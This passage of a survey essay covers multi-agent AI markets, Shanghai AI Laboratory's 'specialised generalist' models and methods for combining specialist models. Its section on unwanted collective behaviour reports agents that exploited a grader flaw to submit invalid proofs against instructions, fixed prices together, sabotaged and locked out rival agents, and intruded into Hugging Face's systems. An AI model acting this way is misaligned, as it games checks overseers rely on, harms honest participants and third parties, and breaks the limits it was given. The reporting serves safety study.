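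Qi and colleagues also added an agent with all four tools to the finance market. It multiplied briefly and then fell back to a single copy, while two kinds of one-tool agent grew to about five to eight copies each. The researchers attribute this to the generalist's prompt, which had accumulated broad instructions while the specialists' prompts had become more precise. This modestly supports the idea that specialists can survive alongside a generalist, though all the agents ran on the same model.

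### Markets with learned bids

In *Economy of Minds*, an agent's bid never changed after it joined, so agents could not respond to prices. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small neural network that learned how much to bid. An agent's profit was what the next agent paid for its work, minus its own bid and computing costs.

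Such a market needs competition. If only one agent can use a piece of work, it can bid almost nothing, and the agent that produced the work cannot cover its costs. In a simulated chain of translators, those producers went bankrupt, which left other buyers without rivals, and the failure spread back through the whole chain. Exact copies of an agent compete until none makes a profit, so their owners have no reason to take part. The market works best when agents are similar enough to compete but different enough for the better ones to make a profit.

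Gemp and colleagues compared a market of cheap agents with a single cheap agent and with a single agent running on a stronger model. The tests included research across four separate document collections and questions that require linking facts from two paragraphs.

| System | Document research | Cost per task | Linked facts | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cheap agent | 48.4% | 0.035 cents | 84.8% | 0.042 cents |
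| Market of cheap agents | 73.4% | 0.102 cents | 85.0% | 0.344 cents |
| One stronger agent | 78.8% | 1.060 cents | 91.2% | 1.677 cents |

On document research, the market came close to the stronger agent for about a tenth of the cost. On linked facts, it was no more accurate than one cheap agent and cost eight times as much. The agents cost 0.019 cents per question, and another 0.325 cents went to the assessor, a separate language model that rated each agent's relevance at every step. Transaction costs like this could cancel the savings from cheap specialists, and a central assessor also makes the market less decentralised.

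The research result also depended on how the agents learned to bid. With a different standard training method, the market scored 40.0%, below the single cheap agent. Gemp and colleagues did not test whether that agent would have matched the market if it had spent three times as much on repeated attempts. The market outperformed one cheap agent working once, but a better model working alone outperformed the market on both tests.

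Prices can guide work to the right agent only if agents bid meaningfully, and *MarketBench* (2026) points out that this requires them to assess their own abilities. Language models estimate their own costs and chances of success poorly, so Gemp and colleagues trained separate networks to set the bids.

The best evidence for markets comes from *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), a follow-up to *Economy of Minds*. Xu, Qi and colleagues trained three small models, each with its own weights and role, both to act and to bid. They compared the group with one model trained to do every role, using the same total training compute. On 50 new research questions, the group answered 21.0% correctly and the single model 9.0%. In a Minecraft task that required gathering materials and making an iron pickaxe, the group earned an average reward of 41.5, against 20.3 for the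 single model.

The bidding itself seems to have mattered. Xu and colleagues kept the trained agents but tried three other ways of choosing which one acts, and even the best of these lowered the Minecraft reward to 25.4. But the agents had trained with auctions, which put the alternatives at a disadvantage. Three models also have three times as many parameters as one, even if the training computation is equal, and none of the models was large. Still, the group beat a single model that had access to the whole task, which is a much better test than beating its own restricted members.

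### Open networks

Google DeepMind tested a group of agents that had neither an orchestrator nor prices. Clark reports in *Import AI 472* that 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems, ranging from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures. The agents had a public bulletin board, direct messages and a library that displayed every accepted proof. They correctly solved 37 of the problems in 57 minutes. Clark reports no test of a single agent on the same problems, so it is unclear whether the group solved any that its members could not have solved alone.

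Other agents have produced new mathematics on an open platform with automatic checking, public leaderboards and discussion forums. By May 2026 they had improved on the best known results for 12 problems. One concerned the kissing number, which is the largest number of spheres that can touch another sphere of the same size. In 11 dimensions, the agents raised the highest known figure from 593 to 604 over a series of submissions, borrowing each other's ideas. This is better evidence that agents benefit from exchanging ideas, although a single agent might have reached the same result by improving its own submissions for as long.

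Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is a test of what happens when agents have no shared task. Over two million agents have joined, and they write posts and comment on each other's. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) posted 2,158 very hard exam questions there without revealing the experiment. Discussions reached the right answer to three of the questions (0.14%). GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two models that many of the site's agents use, answered 7.0% and 15.7% correctly when they worked alone.

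The main reason was that 98.4% of the questions received no comments. Even on the 35 that did, the discussions were right less often (8.6%) than either model alone (14.3% and 20.0%). Li and colleagues also posted 103 simple arithmetic problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments. Other agents replied to only ten of them, but 11 of the 12 attempts to solve them were correct. The agents could combine information from several sources but rarely did. On 50 posts that asked agents to continue a count, only 6 of 17 comments gave the right next number.

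In these tests, Moltbook therefore solved nothing that its individual members could not. Its agents had no reason to answer, and people on an ordinary social network would probably ignore most exam questions too, so Moltbook is not a fair test of every network. The result is still strong evidence against the idea that general ability will appear merely because enough capable agents can talk to each other.

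*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of Moltbook's first eight months, found many of the statistical patterns seen in human online communities. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that short chains of contacts connect agents across the site, but suggested that much of the activity may be a thin imitation of human conversation. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) describes the posts as parallel monologues. A site like this could easily mislead anyone who looks for a patchwork AGI only in the pattern of contacts between agents.

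### Unwanted collective behaviour

Networks of agents can spread bad methods as readily as good ones. After DeepMind's agents solved 37 problems, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Other agents learned of it through the shared library, and within half an hour the group had submitted invalid proofs of the remaining 34. The instructions prohibited cheating, but each problem closed as soon as the grader accepted a proof, so honest agents could no longer solve it.

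According to Clark, 9% of the agents exploited the flaw and another 5% joined in after hesitating, while 62% never noticed it and 24% refused to exploit it and objected. Some of the objectors warned their peers or filed reports, but nobody was monitoring the complaints channel. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* adds that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, and that the library that spread the cheating also allowed other agents to discover it.

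Agents can also undermine the competition that markets depend on. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost them all the same, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices through the public listings. In another experiment, agents shared a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 of 2.4 million.

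Conflicting instructions caused more serious trouble. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the agents began sabotaging each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking out the others or never settled. Better models may reduce this problem, though some of the stronger agents also locked out their rivals before agreeing to a truce.

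The best-known case is the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls it "a canonical event for frontier AI". Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that individually safe agents often do not make a safe group.

People limit such behaviour with reputations, courts and peer review, and Anthropic notes that agents have no equivalent yet. Tomašev and colleagues propose building some of these safeguards into markets for agents, with auditable records, reputations that agents can lose and controls on access to the open internet. These measures would make a network safer, and reputations might also help agents find competent partners. But every check adds to the cost of delegating a task, and the patchwork hypothesis depends on that cost being low.

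## The specialised generalist proposal

Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory and teaches at Tsinghua University, wants to build expert depth and general breadth into one system from the start, whereas agents on an open network have to find each other before they can combine their skills. The programme's Chinese name is often translated as "generalist-specialist fusion". Zhou and two colleagues described it in the July 2024 paper that introduced the specialised generalist.

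### Definition and stages

Zhang and colleagues require a specialised generalist to surpass human experts in at least one task, which they define as reaching the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and to have general ability no worse than an unskilled person's.

The proposal adds a "broad" column to Morris and colleagues' grid of AGI levels, between the narrow and general columns. AlphaFold stays in the narrow column and ChatGPT in the general one. The specialised generalist belongs in the broad column and develops in three stages.

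| Stage | Tasks at expert level | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | one domain | at least that of an unskilled person |
| Competent | about 20% of typical tasks | at least that of the median skilled adult |
| Expert | about 90% of tasks | between the 50th and 90th percentiles of skilled adults |

"Expert AGI" follows the third stage and reaches the 90th percentile on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The 20% figure comes from the Pareto principle, a rule of thumb that 20% of causes often produce 80% of effects. Zhang and colleagues infer that 20% of all skills would cover nearly 80% of everyday situations, but they have no data on skills to support this.

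The second stage is also an odd milestone on the way to AGI, because only the first stage clearly comes before AGI. The second requires a system to match the median skilled adult across a broad range of tasks, which is roughly what Morris and colleagues call Competent AGI.

### The argument for expertise first

Zhang and colleagues' main argument is that if a model reaches expert level in one valuable field, people will rely on it there, and their use of it will produce unusually good training data for the next version. A model that is mediocre at everything, they argue, is of little use to professionals. They expect this feedback loop to be cheaper and faster than raising every ability at once, but their perspective paper contains no experiment that compares the two routes.

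They also argue that each kind of system needs the other's strengths. GPT-4o scored 88.7 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test on which experts average 89.7, but language models still made common-sense mistakes that an unskilled person would not. They say specialist models explore too few possibilities to make discoveries. The evidence for this is weak. The studies they cite found that models' outputs became less varied after developers trained them to follow instructions and human preferences, which is different from training them to specialise in chemistry or medicine.

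Programming has since provided the best support for the feedback argument. Xie (2026), in *周伯文WAIC主旨演讲*, reports a July 2026 speech in which Zhou said that AI's success rate in coding had risen from under 5% to over 88% in a year and a half. Zhou attributed this to programming's quick feedback and clear boundaries. On this account, however, progress depends on fast, clear feedback, and feedback in valuable fields is often slow and unclear; a drug trial, for example, takes years. The developers who used the feedback from programming were also mostly improving general models.

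### Fast and slow reasoning

The 2024 design borrows from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who distinguished fast, intuitive thinking ("System 1") from slow, deliberate thinking ("System 2"). It has four components in three layers:

1. The first layer builds the two abilities separately. Slow reasoning comes from searching through many possible lines of thought, much as AlphaGo searched through moves. Fast reasoning comes from training a model on the conclusions of the slow one, so that it can answer at once, as a chess master recognises a good move without calculating.
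2. The second layer decides which system handles which step. Zhang and colleagues cite SwiftSage, a 2023 system in which a small trained model took the simple steps and GPT-4 took the hard ones.
3. In the third layer, both systems keep learning from new tasks, simulations and experiments. New training can erase old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, so one system should stay stable while the other changes.

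Either system can consist of many models, so the design leaves open whether the result is one network or a group.

The emphasis on slow reasoning was well judged. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 two months later. But o1 was a general model, and other developers soon gave their general models the same ability. This removed much of the contrast Zhang and colleagues had drawn between their route and scaling.

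### From SAGE to Intern-S1-Pro

The later version of the design is SAGE, the Synergistic Architecture for Generalizable Experts. Tsinghua University's *Bowen Zhou* traces it to an article Zhou published in 2024. SAGE's layers, Foundation, Fusion and Evolution, correspond closely to the three above.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has built a series of scientific models on this plan. *Intern-S1* (2025) describes the first, whose pretraining included more than 2.5 trillion tokens of scientific data. Intern-S1-Pro followed on 4 February 2026, with one trillion parameters and public weights. *Towards AI4S 2.0*, the laboratory's announcement, describes it as a mixture-of-experts model that uses 8 of its 512 experts, or 22 billion parameters, at a time. According to the announcement, the model's main innovations are in the Foundation layer, so Intern-S1-Pro is a better test of joint training than of the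 Fusion and Evolution layers.

The technical report, *Intern-S1-Pro* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), argues that a scientific model has to be large because each science has its own notation and ways of reasoning, rather like a language. It cites a translation project in which a model for hundreds of language pairs was 90 times as large as one for a single pair. The training went as follows:

1. The engineers enlarged Intern-S1 by copying its experts into groups, and made sure that every group received copies of the experts that the old model ranked highest. In a trial on a smaller model, a different way of distributing the experts cost more than 20 points.
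2. They continued pretraining on 6 trillion tokens of text and images. About 270 billion of these came from new descriptions of scientific figures, which other models wrote because the captions in papers seldom describe what a figure looks like.
3. They turned database entries, such as those in the chemical database PubChem, into ordinary prose, varied the wording of the questions, and had a strong model write out the reasoning behind bare answers.
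4. They finished with reinforcement learning.

The third step addresses a central problem for the proposal. Zou and colleagues warn that simply mixing scientific and general data can cause "negative transfer", in which learning one thing makes the model worse at another. As a further precaution, they put one kind of instruction before scientific examples and another before general ones. The model therefore learned both in one set of weights, with the instruction marking which kind of material each example was.

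The network also has a separate encoder for measurements over time, such as heartbeats or seismic signals. This encoder can take in from one to about a million readings.

### Scores against general models

Zou and colleagues compared Intern-S1-Pro with leading general models of the time. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is the closest in size, as both models have a trillion parameters.

| Test | Intern-S1-Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2.5 |
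|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciReasoner (149 scientific tasks) | 55.5 | 13.6 | 14.7 | 15.3 |
| Biology-Instructions (DNA, RNA and proteins) | 52.5 | 10.2 | 12.0 | 10.7 |
| SmolInstruct (chemistry) | 74.8 | 48.2 | 58.3 | 53.5 |
| MatBench (properties of materials) | 72.8 | 53.6 | 64.9 | 60.0 |
| MicroVQA (microscope images) | 63.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 55.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 86.6 | 85.9 | 89.3 | 87.1 |
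| IMO-Answer-Bench (olympiad mathematics) | 77.3 | 86.3 | 81.3 | 81.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 74.3 | 87.7 | 86.9 | 85.0 |

Intern-S1-Pro came first on six of the nine scientific tests, and Gemini 3 Pro on the other three. Intern-S1-Pro's largest leads are harder to interpret because it had trained on the dataset that accompanies Biology-Instructions, and the general models may never have been trained on that kind of question. Some of its developers also helped create Biology-Instructions and SciReasoner.

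The successor, Intern-S2-Preview, has 397 billion parameters and allows a clearer comparison. *Intern-S2-Preview* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests it against newer general models.

| Test | Intern-S2-Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology-Instructions | 56.9 | 10.5 | 13.9 | 6.8 |
| MP20 (crystal structures) | 67.9 | 16.1 | 16.8 | 15.6 |
| SciReasoner | 64.0 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 58.0 |
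| MolecularIQ (structure of molecules) | 61.5 | 76.4 | 38.9 | 66.8 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 49.1 | 55.9 | 54.4 | 56.2 |
| ResearchClawBench (whole research projects) | 18.4 | 17.0 | 14.5 | 21.7 |

On SciReasoner, the lead over the best of these general models fell from about 40 points to 3 in under six months. Some of that must be real progress, but it looks more like the result of a change in how the laboratory ran the test, because all the general models in the first comparison scored below 16 and all those in the second scored at least 45. Zou and colleagues had used a setting without extended reasoning.

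The gap on biological sequences hardly moved. GPT-5.5 scored 10.5 and GPT-5.2 scored 10.2, although GPT-5.5 was much better in most other ways. This is the strongest evidence for the programme, because it shows that general progress does not automatically teach a model to read DNA or place the atoms in a crystal. But the advantage is in unusual kinds of data. On tasks closer to a scientist's daily work, such as writing code or carrying out a research project, at least one general model did better. Across all 14 scientific tests, Intern-S2-Preview beat all three commercial models on seven and lost to at least one on the other seven.

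None of these comparisons includes human experts, so they can't show that either Intern model meets the first condition in the definition, in biology or any other science.

### Joint training against specialist training

Zou and colleagues also claim that a large generalist can beat a specialist in the specialist's own field. They compared the generalist Intern-S1-Pro with a language model trained specifically on the Biology-Instructions data. Intern-S1-Pro learned from the same biological information in more fluent wording. It averaged 52.5 on the 21 tasks, against 39.2 for the specialist, and did better on 17 of them.

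Two tasks account for nearly half of the difference in average score. Intern-S1-Pro scored 78.1 to the specialist's 2.6 on predicting how brightly a protein glows, and 72.7 to 19.8 on classifying enzymes. The specialist did clearly better at recognising families of RNA (63.1 to 34.5) and predicting whether RNA and proteins interact (74.3 to 58.5).

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of joint training. Intern-S1-Pro was also larger and was trained on better-written data, and either difference could have produced much of the gain. A fair test would train two networks of the same size on the same biology data, one with general data added and one without, but neither report describes such a test. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Intern-S2-Preview scored higher than Intern-S1-Pro on the same tasks with well under half the parameters.

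The beaten specialist was itself a language model. Biologists' best specialists are systems like AlphaFold, and Intern-S2-Preview was not compared with them. AlphaFold 3 was instead one of the programs used to evaluate the designs in a test of designing proteins that bind to a target. Intern-S2-Preview scored 4.4 on that test, and the best general model scored 2.4.

Bai and colleagues compare their generalist model with five dedicated forecasting systems on seven tasks of predicting scientific measurements. Their model had a lower error than all five on six tasks and practically tied with the best on the seventh. It did well partly because it makes these forecasts in a separate, specialised branch of the network, which produces numbers directly instead of writing them as text.

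### Whether expertise costs general ability

Specialist training did not obviously harm the Intern models' general abilities. Intern-S1-Pro scored higher than Intern-S1 on general tests while covering more sciences, although it was also four times as large. Intern-S2-Preview beat Qwen3.5, a general model from Alibaba with the same number of parameters, on 10 of 11 general tests. But Intern-S2-Preview also had a lot of extra training in programming and tool use, so its scores don't isolate the effect of the scientific training.

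Intern-S1-Pro compares less favourably with Kimi K2.5, which scored 10.7 points higher in programming and 4.5 points higher in olympiad mathematics. Intern-S1-Pro was better at following instructions and locating objects in images. Because the two developers' methods differ in many ways, its lower scores are only weak evidence that specialisation weakened its other abilities.

Bai and colleagues, engineers at the laboratory, warn that training the whole network on each new field could disturb its reasoning and other general skills. They also found that training one model on very different tasks can create conflicts, so they trained one version for reasoning and another for work as an agent, then taught a single model to imitate both. Five months earlier, Zou and colleagues at the same laboratory had presented joint training as a source of synergy.

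For biology, Bai and colleagues tried leaving the main model untouched and attaching a separate "memory" of 4 billion parameters. Both networks predict the next token, and a small router decides how far to trust each:

p = (1 − λ) · p_main + λ · p_memory

If the main model gives a token a probability of 20%, the memory gives it 80% and λ is 0.5, the combined probability is 50%. The average score on Biology-Instructions rose from 56.9 to 60.3, while scores in other fields stayed close to their original levels. Scores rose on 14 of the 21 tasks and fell on seven, including four of the five protein tasks. The gain is modest and poses little risk to the general model, but it comes from adding a specialist alongside the generalist, not from a single system that is good at both.

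### General models that became experts anyway

Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that progress in special skills was extremely slow. Their nearest examples of an emerging specialised generalist were two medical systems. One of these, Microsoft's Medprompt, was GPT-4 with better prompting, so the most expert system they could cite was partly a product of general scaling.

General models have since gone much further, as METR's coding results and the Navier–Stokes proof show, and they have far more general ability than an unskilled person. By any reasonable reading, they meet the first stage of the 2024 definition, though their developers did not follow the programme.

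A supporter could answer that the developers followed the proposal without using its name. They chose valuable fields with good feedback, above all programming and mathematics, and trained models hard on them while preserving breadth. That is fair, and Zhang and colleagues deserve some credit for seeing that depth would need its own training. But this answer weakens the proposal as an alternative to scaling, because the proposal then describes what most leading developers already do.

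### Zhou's position in 2026

In a March speech reported in GMT8 Press' *Zhou Bowen* (2026), Zhou described a shift from "binary opposition" between general and specialised paths to their integration. Elsewhere in China, the Chinese Academy of Sciences released a second version of its own scientific model in July, aiming to break down barriers between general AI and specialised scientific abilities, according to Xinhua's *China launches upgraded ScienceOne Omni scientific foundation model* (2026). Developers are also becoming more open about relying on general models. One of Shanghai AI Laboratory's newest research models is built on GLM-5.2, a general model from another Chinese developer, as Zhao (2026) notes in *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区*.

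Since the summer, Zhou has mainly argued that research will be "the next coding". In an interview with Huang (2026), *AI不应止于“工具革命”，要成为“革命的工具”*, he said that most of the best models scored below 50 in a test of research ability that his laboratory had designed with 100 scientists. He put AI's success rate on complete research tasks at about 3%, with no clear improvement in more than a year. He said no second AlphaFold had appeared because very few scientific problems have the three features that protein structure prediction had: an enormous number of possibilities, a clear goal and plenty of training data.

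This gloomy assessment of scaling applies equally to Zhou's own programme, which was running throughout that period. In mathematics it was soon out of date, because the Navier–Stokes proof followed within two months. That fits his explanation, since a computer can immediately check a proof but not a claim about a new drug.

In response, the laboratory launched a platform in July that connects models to real experiments so that the results can be used in training. Xie reports that a Tsinghua group used it to improve a protein. After two rounds, the new version performed 77% better than the best previously published version, and some of the crucial changes were in parts of the protein that researchers had thought unimportant. The platform is the closest thing yet to the self-improving third layer of the 2024 design. One protein is too little evidence to show that the loop works in general,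 or that a model trained on such experiments gets better at anything else.

Zhou's goal has also become less tied to AGI. In February he called the specialised generalist a feasible path to it. By September he was describing "AGI for Science" in *“AGI4S六问”之再思考* (Zhou, 2026) as a partnership in which AI and science improve each other, and said that reaching AGI was not a precondition. He has also used "fusion" in a looser commercial sense. Fan and Jiang (2026), in *中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当*, quote him comparing general models to water and a company's private expertise to a ship, which rises with the water but stays under its owner's control. In this comparison, the specialist knowledge remains outside the general model, and most of the improvement comes from scaling.

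## Building several specialists into one model

Many developers of general models, including Shanghai AI Laboratory with Intern-S2-Preview, now train specialists separately and then combine them. They copy a partly trained model several times and train each copy in one field. They can then turn the copies into one set of weights by combining their weights arithmetically, joining them as parts of a larger network, or training another model to imitate them all.

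### Merging weights

Merging needs no further training. Let θ0 stand for the weights of the model that all the specialists started from, and θi for the weights of specialist i. The difference θi − θ0, known as a task vector, contains everything that the specialist's training changed. The merged model is

θ = θ0 + Σ λi(θi − θ0)

where λi sets how much of each specialist's change to add. Researchers call this task arithmetic. *Generalizing Agentic Robotics via Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that it includes plain averaging as a special case, in which every λ is 1 divided by the number of specialists.

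The table works through four weights from an imaginary pair of specialists.

| Weight | Shared start | Maths specialist | Code specialist | Average (λ = 0.5) | Full changes added (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| D | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Only the maths training changed A and only the code training changed B, so adding the full changes preserves both, while averaging halves them. Both kinds of training changed C in the same direction, so adding the two changes overshoots. They changed D in opposite directions, so the changes cancel and both specialists lose something whichever λ the developer picks. A real model has billions of weights with all of these patterns, and no single λ suits them all. A refinement, TIES, keeps only each specialist's largest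 changes and, where these conflict, only those in the direction with the larger total.

Arithmetic on the models' weights makes sense only if a given weight has the same function in every model. A network's internal units have no fixed order, since swapping two units along with their connections leaves its outputs unchanged. Two networks trained from different random starting points may therefore store similar things in different places, and averaging their weights usually produces a useless model. Specialists that begin as copies of one model start with their units already matched.

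In *MOPD*, a study from Xiaomi and Peking University, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested merging on an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. They trained three specialist copies by reinforcement learning, each in a different field, and a single model on all three fields together. The last column shows the share of the specialists' improvement that each method recovered, averaged over the fields.

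| Model | Maths | Following instructions | Repairing software | Improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared start | 50.0% | 63.4% | 35.8% | 0% |
| Specialist in that field | 59.2% | 87.0% | 51.2% | 100% |
| One model trained on everything | 58.2% | 84.8% | 48.8% | 88% |
| Task arithmetic | 56.7% | 87.0% | 48.8% | 86% |
| Plain average | 53.7% | 71.3% | 39.6% | 33% |

Task arithmetic came close to joint training, although it did worse in maths. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that merging at least four models with task arithmetic reliably beat the best single specialist in three of four model families.

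Merging works less well the further the specialists have moved from their common starting model. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) merged six specialists at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, each produced by large-scale training on example answers followed by reinforcement learning. Plain averaging recovered 24% of the specialists' improvement, and TIES recovered 42%. The averaged model kept 74% of the gain in understanding business material but was worse than the starting model at general reasoning and agent tasks. Liang and colleagues traced this to where each skill appears on the path from the starting weights to the specialist's. The business skill appeared early, so a small step towards the specialist was enough. Most of the reasoning gain appeared only near the end, which an average of several models never reaches.

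*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, reports the worst result of merging specialists. Averaging models specialised in maths, code, tool use and safety produced a model that scored 36.9 overall, slightly above the starting model's 31.3. When some of the specialists had also gone through mid-training, a further round of pretraining on a large body of text from their field, the averaged model scored 6.5 and could do almost no maths or programming.

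### Joining specialists as parts of one network

Much of this interference disappears if the network stores each specialist's changes separately. A mixture-of-experts design can do this if developers train each expert separately on one subject.

The idea grew out of Branch-Train-Merge, a 2022 method that trained copies of a model on different fields and averaged their next-token predictions. This required keeping and running several whole models. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) combined the copies into one network. Each layer of a Transformer has an attention part, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token by itself. The method turns the specialists' feed-forward parts into experts, averages their other parts, and then trains the whole network so that the selector learns which expert to use.

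That last stage needs everybody's data in one place, which hospitals or publishers may not allow. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, removed the need for it:

1. A developer trains a public model and gives a copy to every data owner.
2. Each owner builds a network with two experts. One is the public model's feed-forward part, which stays frozen along with the attention part. The other starts as an identical copy and learns from the owner's private data.
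3. The owner also trains a list of numbers that represents the kind of text its expert handles.
4. The developer collects the new experts and stacks their lists to form the selector, which activates the experts whose lists best match the current token.

The owners never work together, but their new experts are compatible with each other because each learns to work beside the same frozen expert. A version without this shared reference averaged 38.8% over a wide set of tests, barely better than the public model's 36.9%.

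With experts for maths, code and educational text, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8%. It scored 50.7% in maths, where the maths specialist scored 50.4%, but only 17.3% in code, where the code specialist scored 22.4%. Shi and colleagues also trained a mixture-of-experts model on all the data together. With the same training computation as FlexOlmo, which was enough for only half the data, this model averaged 46.3%. With twice as much computation, it averaged 51.5%. Keeping the data separate therefore lowered performance moderately. The experiment only simulated separate data owners, using public collections as their "private" data.

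An owner can also withdraw their data by having the expert trained on it deleted. This removes everything the model learned from that data, because no other weights were trained on it. When Shi and colleagues deleted the news expert, the model became worse at writing news but changed little in other areas.

Morrison and colleagues' own method, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), extends this to the later stages of training, where freezing the shared parts no longer works. For example, a specialist in tool use has to learn new symbols for calling tools, and it scored 20.3 instead of 46.4 when the shared parts were frozen. BAR lets each specialist change more of the shared parts as it trains. It then averages those parts across the specialists and trains only the selector, on 5% of the example answers.

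| Model | Maths | Code | Tool use | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 31.3 |
| Specialist in that field | 55.8 | 50.4 | 46.4 | 94.6 | |
| BAR, all specialists combined | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 49.1 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 | 46.7 |
| One model retrained on everything, without mid-training | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 | 47.8 |
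| One model retrained on everything, with mid-training | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 | 50.5 |

The overall score also covers knowledge, reasoning and chat. BAR's combined model scores within a point of every specialist in its own field, and none of the averaged models came close to that. But the single retrained model still scored higher overall when it had all the training stages, mainly because of its code results. It was also much smaller, an ordinary network with one feed-forward part per layer, while BAR's best score uses five experts on every token. With only two experts active, BAR's overall score fell to 38.8, so it does not offer the savings in computation that usually justify a mixture-of-experts design.

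BAR is more attractive for a model that its developers keep extending. Replacing the code expert with a better one raised the code score by 16.5 points and barely changed the scores in other fields. If every field takes the same amount of training, adding ten fields one at a time takes 10 rounds of specialist training, while retraining on everything after each addition takes 1 + 2 + … + 10, or 55 rounds. However, improving the original general model means training every specialist again. Unlike FlexOlmo, BAR also can't fully remove a specialist, because each one leaves traces in the averaged parts of the model.

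### Distilling several teachers into one student

Distillation trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another. The version now common among open-weight models is multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from its own attempts. Ma and colleagues describe it as follows:

1. The developers train a general model on example answers from every field.
2. They make a copy for each field and train it there by reinforcement learning. These copies become the teachers, and their weights stay frozen from then on.
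3. The student, another copy of the same general model, answers a question from one of the fields.
4. The teacher for that field reads the student's answer and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token itself.
5. The training procedure makes each token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.

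The size of the adjustment at token t depends on

A_t = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 10%, A_t is −1.6 and the token becomes less likely. If the teacher gives it 90%, A_t is +0.6.

Ordinary reinforcement learning often provides one score for a whole answer, whereas the teacher provides a signal at every token. The method also differs from fine-tuning on the teachers' finished answers, where the student trains only on text from a stronger model, so its training never covers the situations that follow its own mistakes.

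Xiaomi used the method for MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares the student with the best available teacher on 12 benchmarks, and the student matched or beat the teacher on eight. It scored 94.1% on a mathematics competition, compared with the teacher's 93.9%, and 73.4% on repairing software, compared with 74.2%. The student did poorly on web research, where its score rose only from 42.5% to 45.4%, while the teacher scored 51.7%. Its creative writing score fell by 3.9 points.

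*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the same sequence, with separate experts for fields such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports more than ten teachers for DeepSeek-V4. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers, *Motif 3* (2026) seven and *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) five. NVIDIA added the method to its training in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and *MOPD-Router* (2026) also lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as models that use it.

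Some models were built differently. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* that Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 and the Chinese model Step 3.5 Flash learned from the teachers' finished answers instead. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports merging the specialists' weights.

### Whether distillation beats simpler methods

In Ma and colleagues' controlled test, the distilled model scored 58.4% in maths, 85.9% on following instructions and 50.4% on repairing software. It recovered 94% of the specialists' improvement, compared with 88% for the single model trained jointly on everything. More than half of that lead comes from software repair, where the two models differ by 1.6 points, or eight of the benchmark's 500 problems. Distillation reached the specialists' level in two of the fields with about 25,000 to 30,000 examples, not counting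 those used to train the specialists. Joint training needed 150,000 or more in each.

Xie and colleagues, at Apple and Duke University, suspected that earlier studies had tuned one method more carefully than the ones they compared it with. They tested four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and searched for the best learning rate for each method separately. Fine-tuning on the teachers' correct answers then did about as well as on-policy distillation, which took 15 to 23 times as many GPU-hours. On the largest Qwen model, merging recovered 99% of the specialists' improvement, and joint reinforcement learning recovered all of it. Merging takes little compute, but it did worse with smaller models and with specialists in similar fields. Fine-tuning lowered the largest Qwen model's scores outside the specialists' fields by two to three points, while on-policy distillation changed them by less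 than one.

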